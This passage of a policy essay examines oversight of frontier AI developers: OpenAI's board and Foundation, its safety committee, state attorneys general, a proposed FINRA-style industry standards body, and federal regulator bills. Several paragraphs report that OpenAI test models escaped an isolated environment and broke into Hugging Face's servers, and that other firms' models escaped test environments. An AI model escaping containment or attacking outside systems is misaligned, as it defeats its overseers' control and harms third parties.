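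But Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, and Sutskever had written it, so ignorance of the reasons can't explain why they signed the letter. Sutskever's deposition suggests they may have wanted to save the company. The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever remembered Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

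Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, also signed, but testified that she was not endorsing Altman. She feared that her colleagues would otherwise leave for Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to put safety first, according to SarkariForms.

This resembles a bank run, in which even depositors who trust the bank withdraw their money if they expect everyone else to. Microsoft's offer made leaving easier, because employees could go together and keep both their colleagues and their funder. A fuller explanation on the Friday might have stopped people from expecting a mass departure. By Monday it would probably have been too late, since even those who agreed with the board had reason to sign.

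The board therefore lost more because staff and money could leave than because it stayed silent, though its silence probably helped the revolt spread. The directors could still have held out by staying in office and letting the staff go. They would then have controlled a charity with few researchers, while those who left built similar models at Microsoft, where the directors had no authority.

A citizens' assembly would have faced that choice too. Its reasons might have persuaded more of the staff, and Nadella might have hesitated before hiring people away from a body with a real claim to speak for the public. But employees could still have resigned and joined Microsoft, because Landemore and Tasioulas would change only who makes the decision. Overseers with authority over both companies could have blocked the move, but that usually means a government, which they consider too slow and bureaucratic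 for the job.

### The 2025 restructuring

Investors soon asked OpenAI to adopt a structure more like an ordinary company's. In late 2024, they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI dropped its caps on profit. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed it to keep the nonprofit in control, and they reached an agreement with OpenAI in October 2025.

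The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. KPBS (2025) reported that the Foundation received about 26% of the Group, a stake then worth $130 billion. New investment has since diluted that stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, estimates that it may now be about 22%, worth $190 billion.

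The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of stock, Class N, regardless of the size of its stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), this stock gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and the power to remove them. The memorandum applies the word "sole" only to appointment, so it leaves open whether other stockholders could also remove a director. Changing the Group's mission, selling its main assets, or issuing new stock that could vote on directors also requires the Foundation's approval.

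The weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, so they were largely appointing and supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial firms that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on the Group's board, but lets that board decide who counts as independent.

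It also gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who serves only on its own board. Paul Christiano, once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, filled that role on 9 September 2026. He also attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). Summers and Fidji Simo, a director elected in 2024, had left by then, so Altman and D'Angelo are the only directors left from the 2023 board.

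After Christiano's arrival, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the Group's board. If a simple majority can dismiss Altman from the Group's board, six Foundation directors would have to vote for it, and at least four of them would be directors who serve on that board with him.

### A committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a narrower power that may be easier to use. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the Group's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. When the Group's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits.

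When the deal was announced, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 is the best evidence against this claim. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no pushback.

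The committee may succeed where the board failed in 2023, because employees have much less reason to resign over a delay than over the loss of their chief executive. However, Kolter did not say publicly how long the delays lasted or what they cost. If the committee only held up a launch for a week to see more test results, it has not yet faced the kind of pressure that the board gave in to.

The most serious known test of this oversight involved models that had not been released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages in May. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the model testing but advised that the testing did not need to stop. After the attack, the company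 took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

The committee's power to block a release didn't help in this case, but its remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, and the memorandum promises it "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety. OpenAI has not published the contract setting out this right, so outsiders can't tell whether resuming a risky test needs the committee's consent. They also don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

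Its members are part-time directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them check the company, although the Group must supply staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. Taylor described the Foundation at trial as a "grantmaking organization", and said that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the Foundation would give away at least $1 billion within a year. Salaries for a few safety analysts would be a tiny fraction of that amount.

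In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also urged the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee has published little that would let anyone judge its work that way.

### Attorneys general as supervisors

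A charity has no owners who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". It is odd that voters in a state of about a million people elect the official who represents everyone, but the arrangement gives the public an official who can question OpenAI's board.

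The settlement gave both attorneys general continuing access. California's memorandum includes these terms:

- Senior managers of the Group must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group, or a cut in its own Class N rights.
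- The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change and send the Foundation the bill.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes.

In Bovens's terms, this provides information, debate and possible consequences. But the attorney general has no veto and would need to persuade a judge to block a change that the Foundation had approved. The meetings are also private. The Group is supposed to inform the public about OpenAI's progress in an annual report, the first of which was due in late October 2026, but the memorandum does not require the report to cover the committee's decisions.

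California's attorney general has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents about OpenAI's safety incidents, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the first year. These inquiries may show whether the state will enforce the safety conditions it negotiated.

Private litigation has settled less. Musk, an early donor, accused Altman and others of betraying the charity for profit. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). The trial did force the disclosure of texts and testimony that the directors had withheld in 2023.

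OpenAI's finance chief has told staff to expect a public share sale in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights will continue after the sale. The memorandum does not prevent the Foundation's board from giving up its Class N shares, and nine of the eleven people who would decide also sit on the board of the company that would sell the stock.

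## A standards body funded by the companies: the FINRA model

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation each oversee one company, and neither can stop a rival from releasing a dangerous model. A self-regulatory organisation covers a whole industry. It is a private body, funded by the industry, that writes rules for its member firms and punishes those that break them. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the United States.

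In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar, federally supervised standards body for frontier AI. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a version without the government.

### How FINRA works

Brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA and follow its rules, which have the force of law. FINRA examines the firms and brings cases against them. It can fine a firm or expel it, which ends the firm's business with the public. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that a firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the markets, and then to a federal court.

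FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have worked with one recently. Under the by-laws, firms elect most of the industry governors, and the board itself appoints the public ones from candidates its nominating committee recommends. The public governors have a majority, but the public has no part in choosing them, which is also true of the trustees of Anthropic's trust.

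The main difference is that the SEC oversees FINRA. New FINRA rules generally need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones, though it rarely does. Congress has set up similar arrangements, in which a public agency supervises a private body, for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

Even with this supervision, FINRA has a reputation for going easy on the firms that pay for it. Kahn (2026) collects the complaints in *A FINRA for AI?*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", as a warning to investors, but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting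 thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it is not a neutral judge of brokers, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA labelled no firms at all.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026, after a month in which the US government had improvised its controls on AI models. The Commerce Department had used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Thomas had already proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, and Google had adopted the structure in a policy paper in June.

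Hassabis's essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, begins with a prediction that AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away. The plan itself, as described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, has these parts:

- The industry pays, and the US government supervises.
- Independent members hold a majority on the board. Hassabis wanted winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.
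- Developers voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release, and the body tests them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception.
- Once the tests have proved themselves, a frontier model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States, wherever it comes from and whether or not its developer has published it openly.
- If the dangers mount, the body can coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

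Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped draft a government version that would answer to the SEC. But the heads of the three leading companies disagreed about who should have final authority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the first day, like the aviation regulator. Altman preferred a US-led international forum modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but asked for a clear timetable to make them compulsory.

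Thomas complained that the plans said little about who would check compliance, or what would happen if a developer disputed or ignored a test result. He also doubted that Turing Award winners were the right people for the board. The board would approve rules and settle disputes after its staff had done the preparation, so he wanted governors with political judgement and some experience of adversarial oversight, more like activist investors than eminent professors. That seems right for disputes over rules, but a dispute over whether a model is dangerous raises the same worry about expertise as Anthropic's trust does.

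### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

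Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a federal supervisor. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in the Chinese-language summary *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new regulation, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

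The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define what the companies' voluntary promises require, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models, though some in the group thought it lacked resources.

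Accounts of the search for a leader differ, although they draw on the same report. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) states that the three companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, to be chief executive. They had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, as a possible head, according to the same article. 李 describes both as under discussion for the posts of chief executive, chair and science adviser, along with the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for science adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano. 李 adds that the group had not yet formally approached some of the people on the list. The safest reading is that the companies were choosing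 the leaders through their working group and may have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar.

Reports also conflict on whether the Authority has been launched. The detailed accounts all go back to The Information's story, which described a plan. In early December 2026 the target date had not passed, and the companies do not appear to have named a chief executive, published a charter or issued a standard. Until they do, the Authority is best treated as a proposal. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He has said he will spend more time on policy.

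### What the companies lose with the supervisor

| | FINRA, under the SEC | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every brokerage that deals with the public | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; others undecided |
| New rules | Generally need the SEC's approval | Need nobody's approval outside the body |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion, with appeal to the SEC and the courts | Not set out |
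| If the body neglects its job | The SEC can change the rules or act against firms itself | Nobody has the power to step in |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 industry | Not announced |

Suppose testers find that a member's new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and they advise the company to hold it back. In Thomas's design, the company could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and then to a court, but it couldn't deploy the model until the model passed. Nothing in the reported plan for the Authority would stop the company from releasing the model anyway. The other members could expel the company, but it would then no longer be bound by their rules.

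A supervising agency also gives the standards body a reason to keep writing rules. Thomas points out that an industry without supervision has every incentive to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. He would let the agency demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the industry's response was inadequate. Companies that expect this will usually prefer to write the rules themselves.

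Antitrust law is another difficulty, because three rivals that agreed to delay their products could break it even if their motive was safety. Only a statute or some other government act can give them clear protection. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. The Authority may therefore struggle to organise the industry-wide slowdown that Hassabis wanted such a body to coordinate.

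One argument for starting without the state is historical. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how New York's banks supervised one another through their clearing house before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Statutory supervision later replaced this system. Expulsion was a serious penalty because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another, but AI developers don't yet need anything from the Authority. Thomas suggests that the government could change this by buying AI only from developers that meet standards its own testing centre has approved.

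Supervision by an agency also has a drawback. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency supervising an AI body would follow the politics of the day. The Authority would avoid this problem. Thomas would keep the agency but deny the president the power to remove the body's board members, which preserves most of the protection from politics and still leaves the board subject to oversight.

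### Speed and expertise

The case for letting the industry do the work depends largely on its ability to hire experts. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Large-scale testing also needs a lot of computing power. Hassabis wrote that the funding would have to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry. Companies also know which tests are easy to game and which stages of training carry risks that an outsider would miss.

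Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator all of these advantages, including higher salaries, a levy on industry and faster procedures. But he argues that it never has, while it has repeatedly created self-regulatory organisations that have them. His argument is based on how Congress has acted so far, and a frightening enough accident could lead it to act differently.

The claim about speed has held up less well. In July, Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, but nearly five months later it does not seem to exist. Much of the delay came from trying to involve the government, which helps explain why the companies gave up on that part. But even their private version had no settled membership or powers when it was reported.

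### Choosing one's own referee

Three companies are considering who should lead the body that will judge them, and no public official or smaller competitor has a known role in the decision. Christiano, who is on the list of candidates, would not simply defer to the companies, but he sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation, once served on Anthropic's trust, and advises the federal testing centre. The field is so small that almost anyone qualified to advise the Authority will have similar ties.

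The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the credit-rating business, in which the companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that grade them. That arrangement lost the public's trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is imperfect for FINRA, because a bond issuer could switch to a more generous agency, while a broker has no alternative to FINRA. It fits a voluntary body much better, because a member that dislikes its results can leave and stop paying, and the staff will know this when they write up the results.

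The article also warns of "composition drift". FINRA's public governors outnumber the industry's, but their interests can change after they join, so a board that looks balanced on paper may move towards the industry. If two public governors shifted in this way, a 12–10 public majority would become a 10–12 minority.

Competitors suspect that the companies want to shut them out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the safety concerns are sincere but notes that the companies are commercially vulnerable. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the best closed ones.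 Expensive tests would be a minor cost for OpenAI but could ruin a small developer of open models.

Thomas thinks rivalry among the members gives some protection, since each rule costs some firms more than others and at least one firm will always want it enforced. But rivalry helps only with rules that divide the members. It doesn't stop rules that suit all three founders and burden everyone else, or help pass rules that all three would find too expensive. The public has most reason to worry about the expensive rules, because nobody inside the body would have an interest in proposing them.

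A body that three American companies set up without even their own government's involvement would have a hard time winning over foreign governments. In September, more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding international government oversight of frontier AI to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

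### Meta's objection to any common body

Zuckerberg rejects the idea of a common overseer, public or private. ETV Bharat summarises Meta's position as decentralised oversight, in which each company is responsible for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg has also argued that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Huang similarly argues that safety is an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves.

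Meta has a fair complaint about the Authority. 李 reports that Meta was not expected to be among the first companies assessed but could come under the standards later if its models crossed the threshold. The Authority would set that threshold, and Meta could then be subject to rules that three of its competitors wrote, which few companies in any industry would accept.

As a general argument, though, Meta's position is weak. A company has good reason to protect its own customers, but OpenAI's agents harmed another company's systems when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Fladgate notes that by the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. If the incentives were as strong as Zuckerberg believes, at least some of these companies should have done better.

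For now, the companies' commitments are closer to Zuckerberg's model than to Hassabis's. On 29 September they agreed to a voluntary White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its message as "police yourselves". After the administration's AI task force met with signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that the signatories, including Meta, would hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have a committee of each company's board review its compliance by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Each company will apparently pick its own auditor. A shared body could at least prevent companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

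### Proposed remedies

Most remedies try to weaken the companies' control over appointments or money. Thomas wants a nominating committee with an independent majority to put forward candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need the support of most industry governors and most independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto the appointment. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Because the first independent governors can't be elected this way, a statute would have to name them or create a selection committee that included civil society representatives.

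The double majority should produce governors whom both sides respect, but it also gives the industry a veto. On a board with ten industry governors, five could block any candidate by withholding their votes. A nominating committee might therefore stop proposing people with a record of being difficult.

Thomas proposes funding the standards body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its contribution. But the levy would reduce the developers' influence less than it seems to, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest sellers of computing power. Google is a developer itself, and all three have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic.

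The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and proposes keeping industry money out of standard-setting. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but defining what "safe" and "tested" mean would require neutral funding. This deals directly with the conflict of interest, but it brings back the problem that industry funding was meant to solve, because the money would have to come from legislators, who can cut it every year, or from philanthropists, many of whom made their fortunes in technology.

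Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a much smaller body, and set out its terms in a draft for discussion in October 2026. It would ask each developer who inside the company can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and either evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop or an admission that nobody has. The body would publish each answer with its own verdict and the company's unedited reply. It would not regulate anyone, test models or write technical standards.

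The draft is unusually specific about the members:

- There would be five to seven, all publicly named, from fields such as AI safety, public health, investment and law. The companies and funds under judgement would have no seat.
- They would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one.
- Their pay would come from a pooled levy on AI developers and large investors, with no contributor providing more than 20%. Two years of funding would have to be in place before the first verdict.
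- If no developer or fund had taken part after two years, the body would dissolve and say so publicly.

The 20% cap on each funder's share means the body needs at least five funders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could together supply no more than 60%, so the body could not open on their money alone. The removal rule protects a member who offends a funder, because on a five-member body three of the other four would have to vote for dismissal. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

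The draft specifies who may sit on the body but not who appoints the first members or fills a vacancy. Dahl raised the same question about the first guardians, and whoever answers it will have more influence than any funder. The draft accepts that no design can settle the matter for good, since there is "no last checker, only the next one". A bad appointment is less dangerous here than at FINRA or the Authority because this body could not stop or approve anything. A badly chosen member could write a foolish verdict, but the company's reply would appear beside it.

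## A federal regulator: who appoints and who can dismiss its head

Companies can't opt out of federal law the way they can leave a standards body set up by their rivals. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, and the Supreme Court has recently taken away the main legal means of keeping a regulator independent of the White House.

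### Three bills, one department

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills mainly by what they would let the government do. Two of the bills rely on independent verifiers, outside organisations that check a developer's safety claims.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
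| Stage | Revision of a bill introduced in July | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Control over a release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval first | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |

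The SAFE draft goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's existing testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the draft became law. If it passed into law in the spring of 2027, they would begin in the autumn of 2028, a few months before a new president takes office, so Congress would be creating these powers largely for someone not yet elected.

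The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists further sponsors from both parties. The original bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan summarised a revision that would let stronger state laws survive. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Ten days after her summary, Trahan had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

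All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. Donald Trump can therefore probably stop any bill he dislikes, including one that would weaken his hold over the regulator.

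### An under secretary without a Senate vote

The July version of the FRONTIER Act put an under secretary of commerce in charge of the new office, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that the president appoints, and the Senate confirms, every other under secretary in the department. The essay traces the difference to an earlier draft, which gave most of the same work to the director of the testing centre, whom the secretary would have appointed. The procedure apparently stayed when the title changed.

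The omission matters even if it was accidental, because a confirmation hearing is often the only time a future regulator has to answer hostile questions in public before taking office. Senators could ask which AI companies a nominee had worked for and what evidence would persuade the nominee to block a popular model.

The Constitution does allow department heads to appoint "inferior officers", roughly, officials whose work a Senate-confirmed superior directs. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court approved this method for a panel on preventive medicine because the health secretary could dismiss its members at will and review their recommendations. By the same reasoning, if Congress prevented the commerce secretary from overruling or easily dismissing the under secretary, that official would probably no longer be an inferior officer, and the Constitution would require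 a Senate vote.

The strongest powers go to the secretary anyway. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the July bill gives the secretary the emergency power to suspend or restrict a developer when a catastrophe is imminent. The SAFE draft also lets the secretary block a release. An under secretary might run the office well for years and still have no say in the most important decisions.

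The current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, as senators investigate how Nvidia's chips may have reached China. The committee can question him at length, which covers two of Bovens's three parts of accountability, but Congress can remove a secretary only by impeachment. The investigation also shows a problem with choosing the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Its officials would be deciding whether to hold back one of the country's most valuable industries.

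Whatever the bills say, federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so an under secretary who owned shares in a developer could not rule on its models. The law exempts the president, so a president who owned shares in the same company would not break it by telling the secretary to approve a model.

Companies could normally appeal too, because federal courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or goes beyond the statute. Someone who feared a model the regulator had approved would find it much harder to sue. They would have to show that the approval had harmed them or was about to, and courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act against a company. Unless Congress gave the public a special right of appeal, the threat of a lawsuit would mostly push the regulator towards approving models.

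### How presidents gained the power to dismiss regulators

The Constitution requires the Senate's consent for presidents to appoint senior officials, but the only means of removal it mentions is impeachment. The Supreme Court began to settle who else could remove them in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster in Oregon, when it held that a president could dismiss an executive official without the Senate's consent.

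Nine years later the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because they disagreed about policy. By law, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC mostly made rules and judged cases, as legislatures and courts do, so its members were not simply the president's subordinates. Congress relied on this exception for decades when it set up agencies that it wanted to be independent of the president.

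Later cases narrowed it:

1. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) struck down a double layer of protection. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the accounting board's members, and only for cause, while the president in turn needed a cause to dismiss the commissioners.
2. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) held that a president must be free to dismiss the single director of a powerful agency. Commissions with several members kept their protection.
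3. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the director of a housing finance agency, whose powers were narrower.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of neglect or misconduct, and said keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. But the Supreme Court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

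The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is different. In a May 2025 order about two other dismissals, it called the central bank a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with its own historical tradition. This weakens the comparison between AI overseers and central bankers. Congress could give AI overseers long terms and require them to publish minutes, as central bankers do, but a new office in the Commerce Department would have no such tradition to protect its head from dismissal.

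Congress could still pass a law giving the AI regulator's head a seven-year term and letting the president dismiss them only for misconduct. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably ignore the limit on dismissal. The regulator might still have some independence through its own experts, a secure budget and a habit of speaking plainly, but all of these would depend on the president's restraint.

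### Is a commission safer than a single head?

Until *Slaughter*, there was a legal reason to prefer a commission to a single head, because *Seila Law* had left commissioners' protection from dismissal in place. The remaining reasons are practical.

Suppose a regulator is about to refuse to approve a model made by a friend of the president. If the regulator is an under secretary, the president can tell the commerce secretary to overrule the refusal. If the secretary won't do it, the president can fire the secretary that same day and have an acting secretary sign the approval.

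Suppose the regulator is an independent commission of five members, and three plan to vote against approving the model and two for it. Dismissing one of the three would produce a tie, so the president would have to publicly dismiss two of them to get the model approved. If all five oppose approval, the president cannot get it through dismissals until the Senate confirms a new member, because the law that lets presidents install acting officials does not cover members of such commissions.

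A president can still leave a commission with too few members to act, as Trump's dismissals did at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, developers need approval, so a commission that couldn't act would hold up every model, whereas under a law that permits any release the regulator hasn't forbidden, it couldn't stop any new release.

Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, in November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer could generally deploy it only after acting on the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. This protects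 companies from officials who delay a review, but a president could use it to get a dangerous model released by making sure nobody finished the review.

Commissions also tend to include members of both parties, who can publish dissents. That benefit has shrunk because a president can now dismiss the dissenters. The FTC had only Republican commissioners after Trump removed its two Democrats. A commission is also slower in an emergency, although Congress could let its chair order a brief halt alone. On balance, a commission is still harder for a president to misuse than a single head. All three main bills would nevertheless give the role to a cabinet department.

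### Control without a statute

The White House already has a good deal of influence over releases. In its March 2026 legislative framework, it said Congress must "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A 2 June executive order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their models before sharing them with other trusted partners, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

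By early July, the government was doing something close to licensing. Sam Altman called it "bad news" that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, concludes that this formalised a practice of government approval. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as turning the administration's current approach into law.

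OpenAI could in theory have refused, but that would have been risky so soon after the freeze on Anthropic's models. Approval by request is in some ways worse for accountability than a licence. A statute would set out what the company had to prove and by when, and the company could appeal a refusal. When a company agrees to wait, there is no order for it to challenge or decision for the public to read.

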